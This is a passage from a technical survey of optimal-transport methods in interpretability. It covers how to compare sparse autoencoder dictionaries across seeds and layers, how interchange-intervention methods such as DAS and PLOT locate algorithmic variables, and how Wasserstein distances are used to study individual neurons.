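Each term of the sum belongs to one latent. The encoder computes the activation $h_j(x)$, which is never negative and is zero for most inputs. The decoder direction $d_j$ and the constant $b$ are the same for every input. The SAE is trained to reconstruct accurately with few active latents, either by penalizing the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the $k$ largest activations (a TopK SAE). The full set of latents, called a dictionary, usually has more latents than the layer has neurons.

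Longon and colleagues prove that soft matching between two networks with the same features gives a perfect score if the features are sparse enough, they remain distinguishable in each network, and the SAE recovers them exactly. One of their own examples fails the second condition. In it, one network's neurons respond to features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other's respond to 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. With equal weights, matched neurons correlate at 0.5. If a neuron simply adds features 1 and 2, its output doesn't show which one was present, so no SAE could restore the match.

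They tested the idea on small autoencoders that compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Two copies trained from different random starting points arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart with a similarity of 0.5 or more. Replacing the neurons with SAE latents raised the soft matching score sharply at 16 and 32 neurons. The score fell at 8 neurons, probably because the two copies shared few features. For ImageNet classifiers trained from different starting points, the score rose in the deep layers. Linear regression between networks also improved, but only when latents from one network predicted neurons in the other.

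This approach applies soft matching to latents instead of neurons and changes nothing else, so every latent within a dictionary has equal mass. Equal masses are harder to justify for latents than for neurons, because some latents fire in every sentence and others fire once in a million tokens.

### Why two dictionaries differ

The larger difficulty is that different SAEs learn different features, even from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. With 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose the model's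 activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activity about equally well, so the starting point influences which one training finds. Two dictionaries can differ through splitting or absorption. In splitting, one dictionary has a single latent for a general concept, such as animals, and the other has separate latents for pets and wild animals. In absorption, a specific latent also represents a general property, and the general latent no longer fires on those specific cases. For example, one dictionary has separate latents for animals and dogs, and both fire on the word "dog". The other has a merged latent that represents both properties of "dog", and its animal latent fires on every animal except dogs.

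The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. If both features have strength 1 on "dog" and their directions are at right angles, the penalty is 2 with two separate latents. It is only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ with a merged latent that points halfway between them and reconstructs the same activity.

### Energy as mass, and three costs

Unlike a one-to-one matching, a transport plan can describe a split, because it lets one latent send mass to several. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare whole dictionaries. The two SAEs must come from the same location in the same model, and every decoder direction has length 1.

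The mass of a latent is its share of the dictionary's activation energy,

$$a_j=\frac{\mathbb E[h_j^2]}{\sum_\ell \mathbb E[h_\ell^2]},$$

where $\mathbb E$ is an average over inputs. A latent that fires on every token with strength 1 has ten times the energy of one that fires on a thousandth of tokens with strength 10. The shares ignore interactions between latents. If two latents always fire together and point in nearly opposite directions, they mostly cancel in the reconstruction, yet both receive their full mass.

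The cost of a pair is $c_{jk}=2-2s_{jk}$, where $s_{jk}$ is one of three similarities:

| Similarity | What it compares | Formula | Range of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | directions | $\langle d_j,d_k\rangle$ | 0 to 4 |
| Activation | when and how strongly the latents fire | $\dfrac{\mathbb E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[h_j^2]\,\mathbb E[h_k^2]}}$ | 0 to 2 |
| Causal | effects on the output | $\dfrac{\mathbb E\langle e_j,e_k\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\lVert e_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb E\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}$ | 0 to 4 |

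Here $e_j(x)$ is the change in the model's output on input $x$ when we remove the latent's contribution $h_j(x)d_j$. The output could be a language model's scores for possible next tokens.

All three similarities are cosines, so each cost is a squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length 1, and the minimum transport cost is a squared $W_2$. Decoder directions have one entry per neuron, but the activation cost compares vectors with one entry for every token in the dataset. For all three costs, a value of 2 means no similarity, and a higher value means the vectors point in opposing directions. The activation cost can't exceed 2 because activations are never negative.

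Suvorikova and colleagues use two examples to prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the SAE reconstructs the activity perfectly. In the first, the layer's activity always points in a single direction $g$, but its strength $z$ varies. One latent fires for strengths up to 2 and another for strengths above 2, both with decoder direction $g$. Their decoder similarity is 1, but their activation similarity is 0 because they never fire together. In the second, the activity is $z(g_1+g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are at right angles and each has its own latent. The latents' decoder similarity is therefore 0, but their activation similarity is 1 because both always fire with strength $z$.

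Causal similarity is linked to both. If the rest of the network is linear, with matrix $J$, then removing latent $j$ changes the output by $-h_j(x)Jd_j$. The activations and the directions separate when we take the average, which gives

$$s^{\text{causal}}_{jk}=s^{\text{activation}}_{jk}\cdot\cos(Jd_j,Jd_k).$$

A cosine is at most 1 in size, so in a linear network causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity. Real networks aren't linear, but for small contributions a similar bound holds, with co-activation weighted by the size of each latent's effect. Even without this approximation, two latents that never fire on the same input have a causal similarity of exactly 0, because on any given input at least one of them has no effect.

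Decoder similarity puts no such limit on causal similarity. Two decoder directions proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if later layers depend only on the second coordinate, the two latents have opposite effects on the output. Latents with orthogonal decoder directions can have identical effects if later layers depend only on the sum of their activations.

### Splits and absorption as transport plans

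Suppose a latent in one dictionary is split into two in the other. Both have the original's decoder direction, they never fire together, and each has half of the original's energy. If no other latents are involved, the transport plan must send half of the original's mass to each to match their masses. The decoder cost is 0. The activation similarity between the original and either half is $\sqrt{1/2}$, so the activation cost is $2-\sqrt2$, or about 0.59. If the rest of the network is linear, the causal cost is also about 0.59. Whether a perfect split counts as a difference between dictionaries therefore depends on the metric.

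Finer splits have a higher activation cost. For an equal split into $m$ parts, the cost is $2-2/\sqrt m$, which is 1 for four parts and 1.8 for a hundred, close to the cost of having no counterpart. An uneven split has a lower cost, such as 0.23 when one part takes 90% of the energy and the other takes 10%.

The right choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. A perfect split loses nothing for someone steering a model by adding decoder directions to its activity, and the decoder cost reflects that. The activation cost is better for reusing one dictionary's labels on another, because the label "animals" is wrong for a latent that fires only on pets. I wouldn't use the decoder cost alone in either case, because it treats two latents with the same direction as identical even when they fire on entirely different inputs.

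For absorption, suppose an animal latent fires with strength 1 on four equally common words, and a dog latent fires with strength 1 on one of them. The second dictionary has an animal latent that skips "dog" and a merged latent that fires on "dog" with strength $\sqrt2$. This is the best plan under the activation cost:

| | To animals except dogs (needs 0.6) | To merged latent (needs 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
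| From animals (holds 0.8) | cost 0.27, send 0.6 | cost 1, send 0.2 |
| From dogs (holds 0.2) | cost 2, send 0 | cost 0, send 0.2 |

The transport plan moves a quarter of the animal latent's mass to the merged latent, the same share of its energy that the merged latent absorbed. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that this holds for any share, provided the two original activations are proportional wherever they overlap. The total cost here is 0.36. The decoder cost gives the same plan, with a total of 0.23.

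The causal cost can reverse the plan. Suppose the animal latent fires twice as strongly as before, and that each unit of animal activation raises some output by 1 while each unit of dog activation lowers it by 1. The merged latent then raises the output on "dog", but the dog latent alone lowers it, so the cost between them is 4, the maximum. The best plan sends the dog latent's mass to the latent for all other animals, even though the two never fire together. A transport fraction can therefore be safely read as "the share absorbed" only for some costs. This reading also assumes that no other latents compete for the mass, which is never true in a full dictionary.

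### What the plans show in four language models

Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed, using energy as mass and the activation cost. Their most detailed results are for TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. They trained five TopK SAEs with 64 latents each and compared them on stories about animals and stories about family. The table gives average transport costs over the ten pairs of SAEs, without entropic regularization. (The decoder row converts their average cosine of 0.41 into a cost.)

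| Mass | Ground cost | Animal stories | Family stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Decoder | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Equal | Activation | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| Energy | Activation | 0.691 | 0.713 |

All five SAEs left between 14% and 15% of the variance unexplained, so dictionaries that reconstruct almost equally well can still be far apart. For this model, the seeds agree much more when latents are compared by co-activation than by decoder direction. About 30% of latents had a counterpart with an activation similarity of at least 0.7, but only 1% had one with a decoder similarity that high.

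The result also depends on the choice of mass. With energy as mass, every pair of SAEs agreed less on family stories than on animal stories. With equal masses, the difference was indistinguishable from noise. Part of the effect comes from the costs, since latents fire together to different degrees on the two topics, but more of it comes from the masses. The SAEs are the same for both topics, so the difference reflects which latents the stories activate.

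The main analysis used entropic regularization with $\varepsilon=0.30$, which raised the average costs to 1.028 and 1.054. At that setting, the transport cost between an SAE and itself is about 0.38, although the true distance is zero. More than a third of the reported cost therefore comes from the regularization blurring the transport plan.

Two latents can match asymmetrically because one has more energy than the other. For example, one pair of latents fires on words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, the first sends 98.75% of its mass to the second, but this makes up only 54.76% of the second's mass. The second has about 1.8 times the first's share of energy, so even if the first sent it all of its mass, that would make up only about 55% of the second's. The asymmetry could mean that the second latent does something extra, but it could equally mean that it fires more strongly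 on the same words.

The topic difference did not replicate in the other three models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, which had SAEs of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. It ranged from −2.3% to +2.1% of the average cost, and with ten seeds per model at the smaller width it was compatible with zero in all three. The fractions were less stable than the totals. In each of the six combinations of model and width, 55 to 73 of 120 tested fractions differed significantly between topics, so which latents correspond, and how much, depends on the text used for the comparison.

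Energy turned out to be very concentrated. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the latents by energy on separate stories and divided them into groups:

| Latents, ranked by energy | Share of energy | Share of transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | about 50% | 16% to 29% |
| Weakest | about 10% | 28% to 40% |

In these larger models, the strongest group had between 2 and 16 latents out of thousands. Most of them fired in nearly every document, often on punctuation and function words. Weighting a comparison by energy therefore puts half the weight on a few latents that few people would want to study.

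The low cost of the strongest group may mean that training finds these latents reliably. It may also come from the formula, which does not subtract each latent's average activation, as a Pearson correlation would. For example, two unrelated latents that are each active half the time, with strength 1, have an activation similarity of 0.5 and a cost of 1, while two unrelated rare latents have a cost close to 2. Repeating the comparison with Pearson correlations would help distinguish the two explanations.

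Frequent latents may also explain a strange result for Pythia. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared a Pythia SAE with itself at $\varepsilon=0.10$, only 28% to 29% of the mass stayed on the same latent, compared with 73% to 81% for GPT-2 and TinyStories-33M. In a self-comparison at this setting, a cost of 1 between two latents reduces the mass they exchange by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the mass they keep. This much exchange suggests that many of Pythia's energetic latents have almost the same activations. Transport fractions for single latents in that model mean little at this setting.

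None of these experiments uses the causal cost, and none introduces a known split or absorption into a trained SAE to check whether the transport plan recovers it. That would be the most useful next test, since the method's appeal depends on how it handles these two cases.

### Each latent as a distribution

Decoder directions are harder to compare across layers, because each SAE learns to reconstruct a different distribution of activity. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use transport in a different way to get around this. They describe each latent by the hidden states (a layer's activity at single tokens) on which it fires:

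1. Take the 500 tokens on which the latent fires most strongly, and give each one a mass proportional to the activation.
2. Place every token in a reference space shared by all the latents in the comparison.
3. Measure the distance between two latents by the lowest cost of transporting one set of tokens onto the other.

The shared space works because every token passes through every layer. To match latents from layer 5 to latents from layer 11, Cao and colleagues find the tokens on which a layer 5 latent fires and look up the hidden states of those tokens at layer 11, without learning a map between the layers. To compare latents from many layers at once, they join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector per token.

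Multiplying a latent's activations by a constant does not change its distribution, so differences in activation scale between layers don't affect the comparison. Transport distance can also distinguish latents whose distributions have the same average position. For example, a latent that fires equally on hidden states at −1 and 1 has the same average position as one that fires only on hidden states at 0, but the transport distance between them is 1.

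For several ground costs between hidden states, Cao and colleagues bound how far a latent's score could shift if the latent's distribution changed slightly, relative to the largest possible cost. The bound is twice as large for squared Euclidean distance as for plain Euclidean distance. Cosine distance becomes unstable when hidden states can be very short. They also propose a cost based on the directions in which a separate generative model would move the two hidden states. The worst-case bounds don't show which cost finds the best matches. Cao and colleagues use plain Euclidean distance in all their experiments and list this as their main limitation.

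### Matching across layers

Cao and colleagues took 100 latents in each setting and searched another layer for the closest counterpart to each. A language model wrote a short description of each latent from the text that activates it, then judged whether the descriptions of each matched pair were similar. The table shows the percentage of matches judged similar for their method and for two earlier methods that use only decoder vectors.

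| Model and layers | Transport | Decoder cosine | Decoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The gains are small for GPT-2 and very large for Gemma. One likely reason is that the SAEs read different parts of the models. The GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, which is a running total, so a decoder direction can keep its meaning from one layer to the next. The Gemma SAEs read the output of individual feedforward blocks, where there is less reason to expect this. Chaining the decoder matches through every layer in between usually made them worse.

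Most of the improvement on Gemma comes from the shared space, not from transport. Cao and colleagues also tested a simpler method that places the tokens in the same space but compares only their average positions. It scored 55.2 between layers 12 and 13, so moving to the shared space added about 35 points over decoder cosine, and transport added another 3. The simpler method did better than transport between Gemma's layers 12 and 25 (39.6 against 33.6) and between GPT-2's layers 0 and 11 (19.6 against 17.2). In a separate run on Gemma's layers 12 and 13, 16 hidden states per latent were enough: accuracy was 37.6% with one, 61.0% with 16 and 59.2% with 500.

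The judging also favours methods based on activations, because transport picks latents that fire in similar contexts and the judge compares descriptions of those contexts. A more independent test replaces the latents with their matches and measures how well the language model still predicts text. On Gemma, the prediction loss differed by less than 0.0004 across the methods, far too little to tell them apart. On GPT-2's layers 5 and 11, decoder distance had the lowest loss.

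### Digit addition and the Dallas circuit

The digit-addition test lets people check what a latent detects. Cao and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B on all 100 sums of two single digits, such as "3+5=", and recorded each latent's activation on the equals sign. When the activations are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, a latent for "the first number is 5" fills one row. For each of 100 latents, they then used every method to find the most similar other latent in the same layer.

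Ten volunteers compared the choices without knowing which method had made them. They rated the transport matches well above those from decoder vectors and those from a language model that chose by reading descriptions. Descriptions may be too coarse, since "addition" could describe many different latents. But the volunteers judged by the activation grids, and the test did not include the obvious alternative of comparing the grids directly with the activation similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues use.

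Cao and colleagues also use their transport distances to simplify feature circuits, which are graphs of the latents that influence a particular prediction. A circuit can contain hundreds of latents, and researchers often group related ones into "supernodes" by hand. Cao and colleagues instead form the groups by applying a standard clustering algorithm to the distances. To test a group, they have a language model describe it from half of its members and then pick out the other half from a mix that includes latents from outside the group. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

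| Method | Gemma, 50 latents | GPT-2, 50 latents | Gemma, 200 latents | GPT-2, 200 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 60.5% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 73.7% |
| Average position | 56.4% | 67.0% | 62.4% | 71.0% |
| Decoder cosine | 51.9% | 69.0% | 55.2% | 71.8% |
| Decoder distance | 54.9% | 55.7% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Language model | 58.2% | 65.4% | – | – |

The larger circuits did not fit into the language model's context window. Transport scores 1.6 to 4.1 points higher than average positions in every column. The shape of a latent's distribution therefore seems to help more with grouping than with finding a single match.

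The best-known example is the circuit that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Cao and colleagues reduced 50 of Gemma's latents to seven supernodes, which resemble groups made by hand on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring latents. The groups suggest that the model links Dallas to Texas, brings up government-related contexts, and then produces "Austin". The resemblance is a visual judgement about one circuit, with no agreement score.

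### One plan or many

The method of Suvorikova and colleagues transports latents, using one plan for both dictionaries, whereas that of Cao and colleagues transports hidden states and solves a separate transport problem for every pair of latents.

A single transport plan limits how much mass each latent can receive, as soft matching does for neurons, so a popular latent cannot be the counterpart of every latent in the other set. The drawback is that if a latent has 10% of the energy and its perfect twin has 5%, the latent can send at most half of its mass to the twin, and the rest must go elsewhere. Neither effect occurs when each latent has its own transport problem, because each is then matched to its nearest neighbour, as in semi-matching.

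Comparing each pair of latents separately also means solving far more transport problems. Two dictionaries of 6,144 latents have about 38 million pairs, and each pair needs a 500-by-500 matrix of costs between hidden states. Cao and colleagues therefore compare each latent only with the 25 candidates whose average positions are closest to its own. Under Euclidean distance, the transport distance is never smaller than the distance between the averages. So if the transport distance to the best match is smaller than the distance to every excluded candidate's average, no excluded candidate is a better match.

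The definition of a split even differs between designs. Suppose a latent fires equally strongly on four tokens, two with hidden states at position 0 and two with hidden states at position 10. One SAE splits the latent by meaning, so each half fires at only one position. Another splits it arbitrarily, and each half fires once at 0 and once at 10.

| Cost between the original and each half | Split by meaning | Arbitrary split |
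|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0 | 0 |
| Activation | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Transport between hidden states | 5 | 0 |

Only the transport distance separates the two splits, because it accounts for how similar the tokens are, while the activation cost depends only on whether they are the same. However, the transport distance is 0 for two latents that always fire together with proportional strengths, even if their decoder directions are at right angles and they affect the output differently.

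The two designs could be combined, though neither group has tried it. The distances between hidden-state distributions could serve as the ground cost in a single plan over both dictionaries, much as Shah and Khosla used the cost of matching neurons as the ground cost between layers. This would compare whole dictionaries from different layers, with competition between latents and no penalty for arbitrary splits.

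## Ground costs built from the effects of interventions

Neurons and latents both come from inside a network, so researchers can always compare their activity. They also want to compare a network with a hypothesis about how it works. Someone who has trained a network to add binary numbers might suspect that it carries the one, as people do on paper, and ask which neurons represent the carry. But the carry in the hypothesis is a 0 or a 1, with no activation vector or decoder direction, so there is no obvious distance between it and a group of neurons.

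### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such hypotheses. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task, which is an algorithm whose intermediate variables have clear meanings. They then propose which part of the network corresponds to each variable. The hypothesis is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

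The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces one internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base-source pairs on which the two outputs agree.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The algorithm stores two true-or-false inputs in separate variables and outputs true if both are true. The network computes $h_1=0.94x_1-0.34x_2$ and $h_2=0.34x_1+0.94x_2$, and outputs true if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Copying the first variable from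 the source into the base makes the algorithm output true, but copying $h_1$ in the same way gives $0.60+0.94=1.54$, so the network outputs false.

The problem is that the neurons are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, every swap has the right effect. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduces, uses gradient descent to train a rotation so that swapping a chosen number of rotated coordinates reproduces the algorithm's outputs. The researcher has to repeat this training for every variable, candidate place and number of coordinates, which is slow in a large network.

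The example also shows why IIA needs a baseline. Swapping $h_1$ without the rotation gives the right output for 15 of the 16 possible pairs, but making no swap gives the right output for 12, because the output should change for only four pairs. On those four, swapping $h_1$ gives the right output three times, while making no swap never does.

### Comparing a carry with a hidden state

PLOT, the method of Chang and colleagues, uses transport to find where a network holds each variable. One of their networks adds two 4-bit numbers. It reads one column of bits at a time, starting from the lowest, and updates its hidden state after each column, giving four states, $h_0$ to $h_3$. The hypothesis is that these states hold the carries $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ from one column to the next.

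Suppose the base is 0+0 and the source is 3+1, which has a carry out of the lowest column. Copying that carry, $C_1$, into the base makes the algorithm output 2. The table shows what an ideal network would output after each hidden state is swapped, if each state held only its column's sum bit and carry.

| Swap | Output | Change in the output bits | Squared distance from the effect of $C_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
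| $C_1$ | 2 | 00010 | – |
| $h_0$ | 2 | 00010 | 0 |
| $h_1$ | 4 | 00100 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 4 | 00100 | 2 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 00000 | 1 |

A carry and a hidden state share no space, but their effects on the output do, because each effect is a list of five numbers. PLOT's ground cost is the squared Euclidean distance between those effects. It is therefore still a distance between vectors, but the vectors describe what a swap does, not what the neurons' activations are. (The causal cost between sparse autoencoder latents follows the same idea.)

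If the network's output on the base input is correct, the original outputs cancel when we subtract one effect from the other. The cost for a single pair is then the squared gap between the two outputs after the swap, which in this table is their Hamming distance. Before any averaging or rescaling, PLOT's cost is therefore essentially a graded version of IIA's check for whether those two outputs match.

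The full method has five steps:

1. **Effect signatures.** Chang and colleagues make each swap on 3,328 pairs, in the algorithm and in the network, and record the changes in the five output probabilities. They average these changes within 26 families of pairs, join the averages into a list of 130 numbers, and scale it to length 1.
2. **Costs.** They compute the squared Euclidean distance between every carry's signature and every site's signature.
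3. **Transport plan.** They give equal mass to each carry and equal mass to each site, then find an entropically regularized plan. Each carry's row shows how its mass is spread over the sites.
4. **Calibration.** They keep the $K$ sites with the most mass in a carry's row and rescale their weights $w_j$ to add up to 1. The intervention moves the activation at site $j$ by $\lambda w_j$ times the difference between source and base. They choose $K$ and the strength $\lambda$ by accuracy on separate pairs.
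5. **Testing.** They measure IIA on pairs with new base inputs. The revised version of the paper, from October 2026, scores pairs that change the variable separately from pairs that don't.

Averaging in the first step largely cancels the effect of a carry on the next sum bit. Changing the carry flips that bit from 0 to 1 in half of all cases and from 1 to 0 in the other half. Stacking the pairs without averaging, as Chang and colleagues do in a simpler task, avoids this cancellation.

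For addition, they apply the method twice, first to find the right hidden state and then to find the right part of it. The second pass is needed because a hidden state can hold a sum bit as well as the carry. If the base is 1+0 instead of 0+0, copying only the carry should give 3, but swapping all of $h_0$ also copies the source's sum bit and gives 2.

### Results on three tasks

In the simplest task, hierarchical equality, the network sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The two variables record whether each pair is equal, and the network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons. In the hardest task, the language model Gemma-2-2B answers multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The variables are the position of the correct answer and the letter next to it. The candidate sites are first the model's 26 layers at the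 last token, then blocks of neurons within the chosen layer.

The table gives the average accuracy and runtime from the first version of the paper, published in May 2026. The principal components are the directions in which a layer's activity varies most.

| Method | Equality | Addition, 16 units | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT on neurons | 99.1%, 4 s | 83.2%, 34 s | 91.1%, 205 s |
| PLOT on principal components | – | 94.1%, 32 s | 87.0%, 188 s |
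| PLOT, then DAS at the chosen site | – | 97.4%, 64 s | 93.1%, 1,149 s |
| Full DAS | 99.5%, 131 s | 98.4%, 211 s | 93.1%, 13,108 s |

In the October revision, full DAS takes about 3.6 times as much serial runtime as PLOT followed by DAS on addition, and about 20 times as much on multiple choice. These savings are close to the most we could expect, because the guided search trains rotations at one hidden state instead of four on addition, and at one layer instead of 26 on multiple choice. The gradient-free version, which trains no rotations, is 3.5 percentage points less accurate than full DAS.

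In the revision, PLOT on neurons is also less accurate on multiple choice (83.3% instead of 91.1%) and slower (49 minutes instead of under four). The two versions use different data and search settings, so these differences don't measure a decline in the method itself, but they do show how much its results depend on the setup.

The multiple-choice task needs the one-sided unbalanced plan, which lets irrelevant layers go unmatched. In a balanced plan, each layer must receive 1/26 of the mass, so the two variables must split every layer between them. The position variable's share of a layer then depends on how much better the layer fits position than letter, even if it fits both badly. For example, with $\varepsilon=0.5$, the position variable gets a larger share of a layer with costs of 1.9 for position and 2.3 for letter than of one with costs of 1.0 and 1.2.

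For the position variable, the balanced plan led to layer 6 in all five runs, and swaps there had an accuracy of zero. The unbalanced plan led to layer 17 or 19, where accuracy was 69% to 78%. For the letter, both plans led to layer 24, where accuracy was at least 96%.

### Signatures and simpler matching rules

The revised paper tests three kinds of signature on the multiple-choice task. The default is the change in the model's raw scores for the 26 letters, averaged within families of pairs. The other two measure only how far the full output distribution moves on each pair, one using total variation and the other using KL divergence rescaled to between 0 and 1. For the algorithm, both are 1 if the swap changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

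Chang and colleagues also replace transport with two simpler rules. One ranks sites by the cosine similarity between their signatures and a variable's, and the other directly by IIA on the fitting pairs. The table shows results for PLOT on neurons over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Matching rule | Signature | Accuracy | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced transport | Score changes | 83.3% ± 5.2 | 49 min |
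| Unbalanced transport | Total variation | 84.4% ± 4.2 | 41 min |
| Unbalanced transport | KL divergence | 86.2% ± 1.7 | 41 min |
| Cosine similarity | Score changes | 80.0% ± 3.6 | 16 min |
| Cosine similarity | KL divergence | 83.1% ± 3.5 | 17 min |
| IIA | None | 85.3% ± 1.6 | 24 min |

KL signatures do best here but fail when PLOT searches all the layers' neurons at once, reaching 0.9% accuracy compared with 59.6% for score changes. A likely reason is that the KL signature measures how much the output changes but not which letter becomes more likely, so a block of neurons that only disrupts the answer looks like one that holds the variable. A two-stage search reduces this risk because calibration tests six candidate layers for each variable and discards those that give wrong answers.

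Transport beats cosine similarity by about three points with either signature, but this is weak evidence that transport itself is needed. The gap is small relative to the variation between runs, and transport had extra settings to tune. Ranking sites by IIA beats transport with the default signature and takes half the time.

Unbalanced transport can rank sites exactly as cosine matching does. If we remove the penalty on the network's side of the plan, each variable's mass depends only on its own costs. If all the sites' signatures also have the same length, as they normally do with score changes, ranking sites by lowest cost is the same as ranking them by highest cosine similarity. A shared plan might matter more with many variables competing for the same sites, but these tasks have only two or three. For now, I would start with cosine similarity and use transport only if it gave better results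 on held-out pairs.

### What high intervention accuracy leaves open

Chang and colleagues caution that high IIA does not establish an exact causal abstraction. One reason is that a sufficiently flexible search can reach high IIA on any network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if arbitrary nonlinear maps replace rotations. It also reports 100% IIA on randomly initialized language models, which can't do the task. PLOT is less prone to this problem because it swaps only neurons or principal components, but its results still depend on the assumption that the network stores variables in those units.

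A swap can also produce the right answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses earth mover's distance, another name for $W_1$, to show that common interventions, including a version of DAS, push activity away from its natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't.

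Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways had no effect on any test prompt. On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", DAS relied mainly on the planted pathways in 81% to 100% of its successes when individual neurons visibly left their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on such abnormal activity, although this check can miss unusual combinations of normal values. DAS can therefore succeed by using hidden pathways, but there is little evidence that this is common in the unmodified models.

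PLOT's calibration could make the problem worse. When the $K$ chosen sites have equal weights, a strength of $\lambda=K$ gives a full swap, and a larger $\lambda$ overshoots the source. In one equality run, calibration chose $K=\lambda=6$ and $K=\lambda=5$, which is reassuring. For Gemma, however, the search allowed $\lambda$ up to 30 with at most five sites, so it could move some activations by at least six times the difference between source and base. Reporting the chosen strengths alongside the accuracies would help readers judge how natural the interventions are.

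An average can also hide where a hypothesis fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a network to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$" and found a site that seemed to hold the output, with an IIA of about 0.78. The site matched the output well when $o_1$ and $o_2$ were not both true, where the output equals $o_3$, so it had captured one branch of the computation rather than a noisy copy of the whole.

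Finally, IIA checks only outputs and doesn't test the parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) presents six controlled cases in which a hypothesis was wrong, and IIA detected the error in only two. The paper's own measure, which also disturbs the omitted parts to check that they are irrelevant, detected the error in all six. PLOT could add the same check by disturbing the neurons outside its chosen sites.

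## Comparing sets of responses, with or without a shared space

The comparisons so far have mostly placed mass on parts of a network, such as its neurons, latents or layers. They can also place it on the network's responses, so that each item is what the network produced on one token, photograph or run. Ordinary transport works for the outputs of a single neuron, which are numbers, and for the hidden states of a single model, which share the same coordinates. Hidden states from two different networks have no common coordinates, so they need a different kind of transport problem.

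### One neuron against a Gaussian

Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, compare the distribution of one neuron's outputs with a Gaussian. They run text through a language model, record the neuron's output on every token, and rescale the outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 so that only the shape of the distribution matters. The ground metric is the absolute difference between two outputs.

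On a line, matching two sets in sorted order is optimal for this cost, so the distance has a simple formula. Let $F^{-1}(z)$ be the value that a share $z$ of the neuron's outputs fall below, and let $\Phi^{-1}(z)$ be the same value for the Gaussian. Then

$$W_1=\int_0^1\big|F^{-1}(z)-\Phi^{-1}(z)\big|\,dz .$$

A randomly chosen neuron in Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.05, while one of the unusual neurons had a distance of 0.52. The distance is 0.54 for a neuron that outputs only −1 and 1, equally often, and 0.84 for a neuron that outputs 0 on 99% of tokens and ±10 on the rest. A large distance can therefore come from separate clusters of outputs or from rare extreme values.

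A few neurons in each layer had very high scores. Sawmya and colleagues call these Wasserstein neurons. They tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs. To measure this, the researchers divide the difference between two outputs by the difference between the two inputs, after rescaling both, and average over many pairs. They call the result "mapping difficulty" and find that it correlates strongly with the distance from a Gaussian.

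To test how much these neurons matter, Sawmya and colleagues took the 3% of neurons with the highest scores in every feedforward layer of Llama-3-8B and set most of their incoming weights to zero. This hurt the model far more than doing the same to a random 3%, and more than doing it to the neurons with the largest average outputs, the most variable outputs or the largest weights. Performance collapsed when they removed at least 95% of the neurons' incoming weights, which did not happen with random neurons. However, leaving the Wasserstein neurons intact and removing more weights elsewhere was not a good way to compress a model, so the other neurons matter too.

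### The follow-up on syntax

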